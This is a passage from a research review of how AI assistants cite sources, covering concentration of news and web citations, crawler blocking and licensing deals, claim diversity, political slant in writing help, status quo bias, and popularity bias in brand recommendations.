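Zhang and colleagues found that the AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed 10.3. Grok, xAI's assistant, cited no websites in 82% of its answers. Across all the systems combined, 37% of websites appeared only in AI answers, 38% appeared in both AI answers and conventional results, and the remaining quarter appeared only in conventional results. These figures don't show that AI search is broader, because they compare six AI systems with two search engines, and Copilot alone supplied almost half of the AI citations. Someone who uses one assistant sees a much narrower range of websites.

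The same study reports a lower Gini index for every AI system than for Google and Bing, meaning that AI citations were more evenly spread. Only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both search engines, and the researchers suspect this is because those two make so few citations, which leaves them few chances to cite the same source again.

Other studies that call AI citations concentrated also rely on the Gini index. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants, through their websites, 712 questions that real people had asked about politics, health and the environment. The Gini index was 0.68 for all citations combined, 0.648 for ChatGPT, 0.595 for Gemini, 0.563 for Perplexity and 0.492 for Copilot. The combined figure is higher than the figure for any single assistant, which shows how strongly the index depends on the sample. Pooling the answers added together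 the citations of sites that several assistants use, and it also brought in many sites cited only once.

A few sites had very little dominance over the citations, despite a Gini of 0.68. The 25 most cited websites took 23.8% of the citations. Wikipedia, the leader, took 15.2% of that group's citations, or about 3.6% of the total. Since no site had a larger share, the HHI cannot exceed about 360, which is very low. The long list of rarely used sites raised the Gini, and the assistants cited 59.1% of those sites only once.

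A wide range of sources is less useful if many of them are AI-written summaries of other pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos used an AI-writing detector on the text of 19,154 cited pages, and it flagged about 16% of them. Sites outside the top 25 published 97% of the flagged pages. The true proportion may well be higher, since the detector missed about three in ten articles from websites known for publishing AI text.

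News citations are much more concentrated. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed conversations from a website where people ask their own questions and compare answers from two AI systems. The conversations contained 366,087 citations from spring 2025, 9% of them to news outlets.

| Company's models | Gini index for news citations | Share of the 20 most cited outlets | Outlets cited at least once |
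|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 67.3% | 707 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 28.5% | 1,430 |
| Google | 0.69 | 31.9% | 881 |

Perplexity's models have a higher Gini coefficient than Google's, even though their top 20 outlets account for a smaller share of citations. This is again because Perplexity cited many more outlets, most of them rarely. The top outlets' share is more useful for judging whether a few newsrooms dominate. Reuters accounted for 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press for 12.2%.

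An invented case shows how the broad and the narrow findings can both be right. A search engine answers 100 questions with ten links each, spread evenly over 200 well-known sites. An assistant answers the same questions with three links each: Reuters every time, plus two small sites that it cites for no other question. The assistant cites 201 sites, one more than the search engine. Two thirds of its links go to obscure sites, and almost none of the sites it cites appear in the search engine's results. But each reader gets three sources instead of ten, and a third of all the assistant's citations go to Reuters. Its HHI is about 1,130, compared with 50 for the search engine. Researchers would therefore call the assistant broader if they counted sites and narrower if they measured the leading outlet's share.

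### News outlets

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, reports in *AI's got news for you* that 24% of people use AI weekly to find information. Its study of news sources has had the most influence on the UK debate. In October and November 2025, IPPR sent 100 news queries to four AI tools, with personalisation turned off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the leading outlet received an average of 34% of each tool's links to news publishers.

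| Tool | Most cited outlet | Share of the tool's news links | Was the BBC cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | Yes |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | No |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | Yes |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | No |

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports shares of answers, which are larger than shares of links because one answer can cite several outlets. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most popular and most trusted news outlet. These figures cover only news links, and news publishers accounted for 40% of the tools' sources, so the leading outlet received about one link in seven overall. The sample is also small, and Google showed an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries.

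In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined whether 34% is unusual. He computed an HHI for each tool from the shares of its ten most cited news brands, then compared the results with 2017 figures for online news that people in the UK reached directly or through search, aggregators or social media. All four tools were far more concentrated than any of those routes. The leading outlets account for much of this because an HHI squares each share, so a 41% share alone adds 1,681 points.

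Nielsen points out that the two sets of data are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people visited, while the 2026 figures count links in replies to invented queries. Eight years also separate them, and news reading in general may have changed. But a larger study of 77 countries and seven AI systems, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), points the same way. It found that AI citations were more concentrated than the public's attention, both by outlet and by owner. When the question was in a country's own language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as much as commercial outlets of the same size.

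*AI News Audit*, by Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University, examined how AI assistants credit the newsrooms they draw on. The researchers first asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For stories that predated a model's training cutoff, 74% of replies showed at least some knowledge of the event, and 92% of those gave no source. Across all replies, the models recommended a news outlet for further reading 6,845 times, and 63% of these recommendations went to the public broadcaster CBC, the Globe and Mail and CTV. Most of the recommendations came from Claude, which tends to suggest outlets when it doesn't know the answer, so this pattern depends heavily on one assistant's habits.

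Bridgman and Owen then turned web search on and asked about the subjects of 140 recent articles. In 52% of the replies the models linked to some Canadian news site, but depending on the model, only 1% to 16% named the outlet that had published the article. When the question itself named the outlet and asked for sources, the figure rose to between 74% and 97%. The models covered the distinctive content of paywalled articles almost as often as that of free ones, 64% against 70%, usually because a free version of the story existed elsewhere. A citation can therefore reward a site that repeated the news and leave out the newsroom that found it. This part of the study used the companies' cheaper models through their APIs. (The researchers used Claude throughout the project, including for drafting, and it is one of the four assistants they tested.)

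### Crawler blocking and licensing deals

The BBC's absence from two of the four tools has more to do with its robots.txt file than with its quality. Many publishers use such a file to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. Google offers publishers a separate setting, Google-Extended, which keeps their pages out of Gemini's training and citations without affecting their place in Google Search.

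For Gemini, the effect of blocking is about as clear as observational evidence can make it. Grossman and colleagues found 21 major publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, although Google Search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended. AI Overviews, which the setting does not affect, also cited blocking sites less often than Google Search did, even after the researchers accounted for popularity and subject. This weaker result doesn't prove that Google penalises publishers for blocking, because sites that block may differ in other ways, such as having a paywall.

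Blocking works only if the AI company goes along with it. The BBC also blocks Perplexity, but Perplexity still cited the BBC more than any other outlet. Tobitt reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity replies that it follows robots.txt, and that it has changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they do too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar split. Grok 4 cited BBC articles for 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 for 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for none. The paper suggests that differences in crawling policy matter at least as much as differences in search quality.

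Many publishers have made the same choice as the BBC. In the sample used by *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about 75% had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 61.3% of reputable news sites mention an AI crawler in it, compared with 12.3% of misinformation sites. Blocking could therefore leave assistants with a less reliable pool of sources, although the small credibility gap for AI Overviews suggests that ranking can partly offset this.

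Two assistants can cite different sources for the same question because their companies have licensing deals with different publishers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 deals between rights holders and AI companies as of April 2026. OpenAI's partners include the Financial Times, Le Monde and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and reportedly receives more than $250 million from its deal. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), some news outlets block all the popular AI crawlers except the one run by the company that pays them.

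It is harder to establish whether a deal also makes an assistant cite its partner more. Yang's lists offer some evidence that it does. The Financial Times was the third most cited outlet for OpenAI's models, with 7.0% of their news citations, and did not reach the top 20 for Google's or Perplexity's. But the Wall Street Journal didn't reach OpenAI's top 20, despite the News Corp deal. The Guardian has an agreement with OpenAI and ranks first on ChatGPT, but it has an even larger share on Gemini, which that agreement does not cover. And in Canada, where no news organisation had a comparable deal when Bridgman and Owen wrote, a few well-known outlets still dominated the models' mentions. Licensing probably increases citations for some outlets, but a few outlets can dominate without it. A stronger test would track an outlet's citations on several assistants before and after it signs a deal or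 starts blocking.

Publishers had no equivalent choice for AI Overviews when IPPR published its study in January 2026. They could keep their content out only by accepting less visibility in Google Search, and they were already worried about losing clicks. That month, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google let publishers opt out, and Google said it was exploring ways to do so. IPPR also wants standard labels showing readers how an AI tool selects its news sources.

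### Gaps in the evidence

None of these studies can show how often real people see a given source. Chen and colleagues used templates, and IPPR used invented queries. Yang used questions from real users, as did Allaham and Diakopoulos, but many of those users had come to a website for testing AI systems, and each question counted once however common it is in ordinary use. An outlet that dominates the answers to one very popular question may reach more readers than an outlet that appears in the answers to a thousand rare ones. Only the AI companies have the data to weight answers by how many people receive them.

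Studies also largely leave out personalisation, since researchers usually work logged out or turn memory off. Grossman and colleagues did run 100 queries from one author's signed-in Google account. In AI Overviews, the results differed from the automated ones no more than two automated runs differed from each other. In ordinary search, they differed only slightly more than that. This supports their data collection method, but a single account can't show how sources vary between people with different histories.

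Citations also don't fully show what shaped an answer. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) notes that earlier audits observe only the answers, so they cannot distinguish pages the system failed to find from pages it found but did not cite. Chen and colleagues recorded the extracts GPT-4o received before it ranked well-known products. On average, 16% of the brands in its rankings appeared in none of the extracts. Counting links would not reveal that these brands came from the model's memory.

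It is hardest to tell whether the sources an assistant left out were better than the ones it cited. Credibility ratings apply to whole websites, while the best page on a question may be on a small site that nobody has rated. Researchers can't tell from user satisfaction either. In 1,534 comparisons where people preferred one of two answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between their choice and the quality or political leaning of the outlets, though people tended to prefer longer answers. Researchers would have to read the pages the assistant left out and judge whether they would have improved the answer.

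## Which claims and positions answers put forward

Two answers can cite entirely different sources and still make the same claims. If one assistant links to the BBC and another to the Guardian, both articles may repeat the same news agency report. Two answers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same page. To find out what readers learn, researchers have to examine the text of the answers, either by counting the distinct claims or by classifying the position each answer takes.

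### How to count claims

Wright and colleagues counted the claims that 27 language models, released between late 2022 and 2025, made about 155 topics. The topics were 30 general subjects, such as free speech and nuclear weapons, and 125 people and events from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the Falklands War. Each model answered 200 requests per topic, with wording such as "write me an essay about", both with and without extracts from retrieved web pages, for a total of 1.7 million answers.

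Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, split the answers into separate claims, three sentences at a time, and kept only those about the topic, which left 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims with the same meaning, counting two claims as the same if each implied the other. Embedding similarity would have been too crude a test, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94, although they contradict each other.

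Samples of equal size miss more from a varied model than from a repetitive one, so the researchers estimated each sample's coverage, the probability that one more claim would fall into a group already in the sample:

V = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one claim, and f₂ the number with exactly two. If 100 claims include 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two, V is about 0.80, so about one in five further claims would be new. For each topic, the researchers shrank the models' samples until all had the same coverage as the least complete sample. They then calculated the effective number of claims from the entropy.

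In a check, about 14% of the ungrouped claims should have been in a group, so the effective numbers are somewhat too high. This distorts comparisons between models less, as long as the errors affect all of them about equally.

### Which models make a wider range of claims

Answers became more varied over the three years. In most model families, newer versions scored higher for variety. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 improved the most, while Alibaba's Qwen models did not follow the trend. This is evidence against the idea that each new generation gives narrower answers, but not against theories of knowledge collapse, which hold that heavy use of AI gradually narrows what a society knows.

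Every model still scored below the baseline of up to 40 Google results per topic. GPT-5's effective number of claims averaged 2,621 per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's press release on the study, describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google. The correct figure is about 16%, because 18.7% is how much more varied the web pages were than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, since the web sample was less complete than the models' samples. Each model's figure comes from 200 answers per topic, so it describes what many users could encounter between them, and a single reader sees only a small fraction of that.

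Answers from memory alone had an average effective number of 940 distinct claims, and retrieval added about 657. Variety fell as models got larger. Small models scored about 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 lower than medium-sized ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so give the same facts each time. But small models may also make more mistakes, and each new falsehood counts as a distinct claim. The study did not check accuracy, so it can't separate these explanations.

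Retrieval helped more with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with topics from the other countries. The researchers had collected the web pages with a US search. An assistant can only pass on variety found in its search results, and the gain from retrieval was larger for countries whose topics had more varied results, with a correlation of 0.73.

The models' claims also reflected English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge. For eight countries, the researchers matched the claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The English version was clearly better represented for five of the eight, and the local version never had a clear lead. Some of this is to be expected because all the prompts were in English. But asking in another language may not solve the problem, since Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often searches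 only in English even when the question is in Chinese.

### The slant of writing help

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether the different claims in a response all favour the same side when people ask for help with writing and don't request a slant. They took 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from logs of real conversations. They worded each issue in a neutral way ("capitalism"), a positive way ("capitalism being good") and a negative way. All the combinations make 2.49 million prompts.

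In November 2024 the researchers ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models and collected five answers to each prompt. A classifier model labelled each answer on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against, with a separate label for refusals. The researchers counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its answers had the same label.

With neutral wording, every model had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, staying balanced on 69 and taking a side on 111. It almost always wrote a balanced text on the ethics of abortion, but it wrote overwhelmingly in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, issues that also divide Americans.

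Switching to another model would rarely have changed the slant. The researchers compared how the models in each pair distributed their answers over the labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). No pair averaged more than 0.02. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where Qwen was less critical than the models from Western developers.

Users who ask for one side of an issue usually get it. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when the prompt was positive and consistently negative ones on 197 when it was negative, though it often added a point from the other side. But the more one-sidedly it favoured an issue by default, under neutral wording, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request.

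On 20 issues with data on US voters, all the models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The average gap was about 0.3 for Democrats and 0.8 for Republicans, on a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour). The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not represent US politics.

Newer models differ more from each other. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 77 of the IssueBench templates with 107 Swedish policy proposals and collected 148,302 responses from six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. The table gives the number of proposals for which at least half of a model's answers to the neutral prompts had the same label.

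| Model | Balanced | In favour | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 48 |

No model had a majority against any proposal, probably largely because of how the prompts were worded. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favor. The models other than Grok also tended to support a third legal gender and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, with average scores of +0.83 and +0.79 on a scale from −2 to +2. These proposals have opposing aims, so the models seem to have argued partly for whatever the prompt proposed. Grok was more consistent, scoring −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal. It was also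 more conservative than the others on migration and crime. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another.

In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested the effect of wording directly by comparing IssueBench-style templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written to resemble real requests. Human raters found these prompts about as realistic as prompts from actual logs. Across six topics, GPT-5.4 mini's answers to neutral templates were on average 0.48 points away from balance on the same −2 to +2 scale, compared with 0.07 points for the realistic neutral prompts.

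Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of that difference. The neutral template for Ukraine referred to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model seems to have read as a criticism of Russia. The realistic prompts may err in the other direction, because Claude had instructions to make the neutral ones even-handed, and an even-handed question could encourage a balanced answer. But IssueBench probably overstates the slant on issues whose names contain a judgement, such as "helping the homeless". That explanation works less well for gender-inclusive language, whose name doesn't favour either side.

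### Advice and the status quo

The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) summarises a study in which Seth Wynes and colleagues tested 11 models for status quo bias, a preference for existing conditions over change. They sent the models nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy.

The policy questions were the most controlled. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) built 24 scenarios by combining four topics, such as animal welfare and biodiversity, with three user roles and two phrasings. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The study varied the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps and presented each version both as a new plan and as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each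 of six chatbots.

The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan was already in place and about 34% when it was new. The odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans, although the rate only roughly doubled. In the turbine example, a chatbot advised against both introducing the pause and repealing it. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so the tendency to favor existing plans was widespread.

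Results were weaker for the other topics. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating, where 21% of the suggestions were heat pumps. Chatbots were 4.1 times as likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. They also suggested electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but less often than people in either country buy them. Either caution or outdated training data could explain that shortfall, because electric cars were rarer when people wrote much of the training text.

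A tendency to answer "no" might explain part of the policy result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* covers a study in which language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas and also tended to answer "no", even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". A chatbot that always answered "no" to the turbine questions would reject both the new pause and its repeal, which would look the same as status quo bias. Asking whether to keep the existing policy, as well as whether to repeal it, would help separate the two biases.

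Favouring an existing policy can also be reasonable, because repeal has drawbacks and people may have planned around the rule. The bias sometimes helps the climate, since rejecting the new turbine pause preserves emissions savings. But Wynes worries that a general reluctance to change slows climate action, because most existing conditions involve high emissions.

The models' stated views are a poor guide to this kind of advice, because a model can evidently support a goal in general and still advise against a new measure that would serve it. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that language models often give environmentally progressive answers to questionnaires, with no systematic link to a model's origin or size. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o-mini wrote in favour of cutting emissions.

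### When similar answers are justified

Some answers should be the same every time. Nearly every account of the Berlin Wall, for example, should mention that it fell in 1989. The same can hold for positions. Röttger and colleagues note that a consistently negative stance may be desirable on 25 of their 212 issues, which concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Wynes makes a similar exception for proven medical advice. Uniform answers are justified when the evidence or a very broad moral consensus strongly favours one claim or position, but they are too narrow when they leave out others with comparable support.

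A diversity score can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose experts accept ten claims about a medicine. One assistant makes four of those claims, all equally often. Another makes the same four claims and twelve false ones, all equally often. The effective number is 4 for the first assistant and 16 for the second, but both leave out the same six accepted claims.

A study could fix this by pooling claims from AI answers and web pages and asking experts to rate each claim's evidence and importance without knowing its source. The researchers could then count the important, well-supported claims that an assistant never makes. The Wikipedia comparison by Wright and colleagues is a step in this direction because it counts only claims that also appear in an encyclopedia article, although Wikipedia has gaps and errors.

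Researchers could also change the evidence and check whether the answers change with it. They could give an assistant ten studies of a treatment and vary how many find that it works. If the assistant's confidence reflects the evidence, it should recommend the treatment less firmly when the studies split five to five than when they split nine to one. If its answers stay the same, the default comes from something other than the evidence. The Waterloo scenarios allow a similar test, since the size of the trade-off runs from 1% to 100%. Researchers could find how large the downside must be before a chatbot abandons a new plan, and how large before it abandons an existing one. The difference would show how much more of a downside it accepts to avoid a change, and researchers could then judge whether the real drawbacks of repeal could justify that much.

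For questions about what people think, a survey can show the correct range of answers. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' answers. The models' answers covered too narrow a range.

Many political questions mix facts with values, which makes a single label for a whole essay hard to interpret. The evidence that carbon emissions warm the planet is overwhelming, so every essay on climate change should agree about that. How much a country should pay to reduce emissions depends partly on how people weigh present costs against future harm. An essay entirely in favour of reducing emissions could be right about the science and one-sided about the policy. Researchers could split each essay into claims, as Wright and colleagues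 do, then check the factual claims against the evidence and measure slant only in the rest.

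## Which brands and products assistants recommend

When answering shopping questions, assistants name well-known brands more often than obscure ones, a tendency researchers call popularity bias. A brand may be well known because its products are good, so this tendency doesn't show whether the name itself affects the advice. Testing that requires changing the brand name while keeping the product the same.

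### Popularity in shopping answers

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured popularity bias in Italy. They wrote 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, based on what people there type into Google, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They sent each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar through their APIs, both alone and after each of three short descriptions of the buyer, with web search on and off. Each model answered every combination ten times, for a total of 19,200 answers.

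The analysis covers 1,176 brands that at least one system mentioned five or more times in a sector. The researchers measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for its name on Google. With web search on, the systems mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. That difference is small in absolute terms, but even the most popular fifth of brands appeared in only 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the system, because each answer covers one kind of product and most brands in the sector don't sell it. The sample also leaves out brands that the systems never mention, so the real gap is wider if most of those are obscure.

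Web search barely changed the overall effect of popularity. A tenfold increase in popularity added 0.87 percentage points to a brand's mention rate with search off and 0.89 with search on. But search strengthened the link with popularity for insurance on GPT-5.5 and Perplexity, and weakened it for travel on GPT-5.5 and sport on Perplexity. Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls where it could, so even its results with search on come largely from memory.

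Information about the buyer had a larger effect. Without a description, a tenfold increase in popularity added 0.98 points. It added 0.80 with the first description, of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, and 0.85 when only the attitude to price changed. With the third description it added 0.89, which was not clearly different from the result with no description. The model probably relies less on the best-known names when it can match brands to a budget or a life stage.

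The study didn't compare assistants with ordinary search, so it can't show whether they favour popular brands more than Google's results do. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) cites work in which recommenders built on language models showed less popularity bias than traditional ones.

### Brand names in the first search

Search may change the recommendations so little because a model can put brand names in its queries. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before seeing any web pages, and the questions named no brands, so any brand in that query comes from the model's memory. If someone asks about cruises, the model might look up the prices of two cruise lines it already knows. Pages about those two lines would then fill the results, and the model would find a smaller line only if one of those pages mentioned it or it appeared in a later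 search.

In travel, 45% of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned from the most popular fifth were already in its first search, compared with 7% from the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The other two sectors showed no clear difference between popular and less popular brands, so this route can explain only part of the popularity bias.

The pages a search returns still affect the answer. Two answers to the same question tended to mention the same brands when they came from similar searches. Of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned, 95.5% appeared in at least one returned source. This doesn't show that the model got the brands from those sources, because searching for a brand by name nearly always returns a page that mentions it.

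### One page under different names

An audit cannot separate the effect of a brand's name from the merits of its products, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave four models (the three from the audit and DeepSeek V3.2) a question and five product pages to rank, with web search off. They changed only the brand and product names on one page and left the other four pages unchanged. For a question about running shoes, the original page came from ASICS. Other versions replaced ASICS with Nike, which is better known in Italy, Mizuno, which is less known there, or Kervino, a made-up brand.

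The researchers also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the page in three ways without changing any facts: one with a clearer structure, one in smoother prose and one in a more authoritative tone. They collected 38,400 rankings using 24 questions, and varied the order of the pages to cancel position bias.

| Comparison | Places gained by the first version (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product vs invented brand and product | 0.44 (0.23 to 0.69) |
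| Real brand vs invented brand, both with an invented product name | 0.30 (0.13 to 0.51) |
| Less-known real brand vs invented brand, same invented product name | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.30) |
| Better-known vs less-known real brand, same invented product name | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.22) |
| Rewritten text vs original text | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.05) |

The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real name and 3.65 under an invented one, a drop of 0.44 places. The drop was larger for fashion and beauty (0.68) and insurance (0.56) than for travel (0.27) and sport (0.26). Rewriting the page had almost no effect, although results can be very different in tests that let the new text add claims.

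The models favoured familiar brands over an invented one, a pattern the researchers call familiarity bias. Among real brands, fame made no clear difference. The popularity bias in the audit therefore probably arises mostly when a model selects which brands to mention, rather than when it compares pages it already has. A real new brand might also do better than an invented one, because a search could find reviews and news coverage of it.

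*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found a much larger effect in a simpler test. The test listed ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

The real brand lost its lead when an invented brand had even modestly better figures. An invented brand rated 0.1 stars higher won 64% of the time on average, and the researchers estimate that 0.075 stars would be enough to win half the time. A 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews had the same effect. The models differed widely: at 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude. With Claude, its share of wins levelled off at 42.5% even when its rating was much higher.

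Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rank across a wider range of products, and the brand explained 1.2%. The figure for brands is low partly because the study included clearly good and clearly bad products, whose rank a name could hardly change. Among products of medium quality, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and invented ones 5.6. Brand names seem to matter mainly when products are otherwise similar. This would also explain why the name had less effect in the study by Monaco and colleagues, where the five pages differed in many other ways.

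A tiebreaker only helps a brand that reaches the model. In a small test, Chu and Hou added a retrieval step that gave the models only the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. The real brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. This result may not carry over to commercial search systems, which are more elaborate.

### Survey fame, company size and search interest

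Studies that measure popularity in other ways find a weaker link. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws its list of competing brands mainly from market data, so it can also identify established brands that the models left out. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They repeated each request 40 times per model without web search, which produced 1,200 lists.

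Many large brands never appeared in the models' recommendations. The drill lists omitted Craftsman and Black+Decker, the jacket lists omitted L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer, and the coffee maker lists omitted Braun and Philips. Every drill list included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. The recommendations had little connection with a commercial measure of how readily each brand comes to mind. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favour premium brands over mass-market ones.

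Google search interest was the best predictor. The researchers scored each brand 1 for first place in a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it was absent. After they adjusted both measures to reduce the influence of extreme values, this score correlated with search interest at 0.63. In both this study and the Italian audit, models more often recommend the brands people search for, so Malthouse and colleagues' conclusion that there is little popularity bias conflicts less with the audit than it seems to. They counted searches that combined the brand with the product, which probably reflect a reputation for that product better than general fame does. Neither study can show that search interest causes the recommendations.

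In one study, larger companies generally appeared more often in assistants' answers, but the largest company led in only two of five industries. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) tracked 50 brands in business software, consulting, financial technology, e-commerce and health technology. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were asked 250 questions five times each in February 2026 and again in September. The rank correlation between company size and how often a company appeared was 0.635 in February. In business software, HubSpot appeared in 40% of answers and Salesforce in 34%, although HubSpot has less than a tenth of Salesforce's revenue.

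Recommendations were also less concentrated than revenue in every industry. In business software, for example, the Gini index was 0.19 for recommendations and 0.81 for revenue. This is weak evidence that assistants make markets less concentrated, because an answer that names five companies can count as a full recommendation for each, while a customer's money goes to one supplier or is split among several. A fairer comparison would use the assistant's single recommendation or, better, the purchases that follow.

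### Agreement between systems

The brand each system named most often was the same for all three on 57.2% of Żatuchin's questions in February and 60.8% in September. If each system had named its usual brands regardless of the question, they would have agreed on about 5.9%. In February, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which both answered from memory, agreed on 74.0% of questions, and each agreed with Perplexity, which searches the web, on about 64%. As with Hou and Tang's puzzles, asking a second assistant often adds little, especially if neither assistant searches the web.

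These rates count only the ten brands that Żatuchin chose for each industry. Every answer to a question about offering telehealth to patients named Doxy.me, which was not among the ten. Such omissions could make agreement look higher or lower than it is. Errors in counting names also have a large effect. The first version of the study counted the consulting firm EY in 2,912 answers instead of 437, because the program also found "ey" inside words such as "they" and "key". This correction and others raised the February agreement from 41.6% to 57.2%.

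### Repeats and rewording

The number of repeats an audit needs depends on what it compares. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin measures reliability as the share of the variation in average results that comes from real differences between questions:

G = B / (B + W/n)

B is the variance between questions, W is the variance between repeated answers to one question, and n is the number of runs per question. A common target is G = 0.8, which requires n = 4W/B. For the 250 industry questions, W was 0.080 and B was 0.414, so n is about 0.8 and one run is enough. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, W was 0.082 and B was 0.006. The formula then gives more than 50 runs, but the estimate is too uncertain to support any specific number.

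These calculations cover only the number of brands an answer names. Finding a difference between two conditions, such as prompts with and without a budget, takes more runs. With one model and one prompt, an auditor needs 15 to 25 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference. With five runs, the chance is 15% to 23%. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for all audits. Żatuchin withdrew that advice after finding that some of the results behind it came from synthetic data, and he now recommends a pilot study to estimate the two variances.

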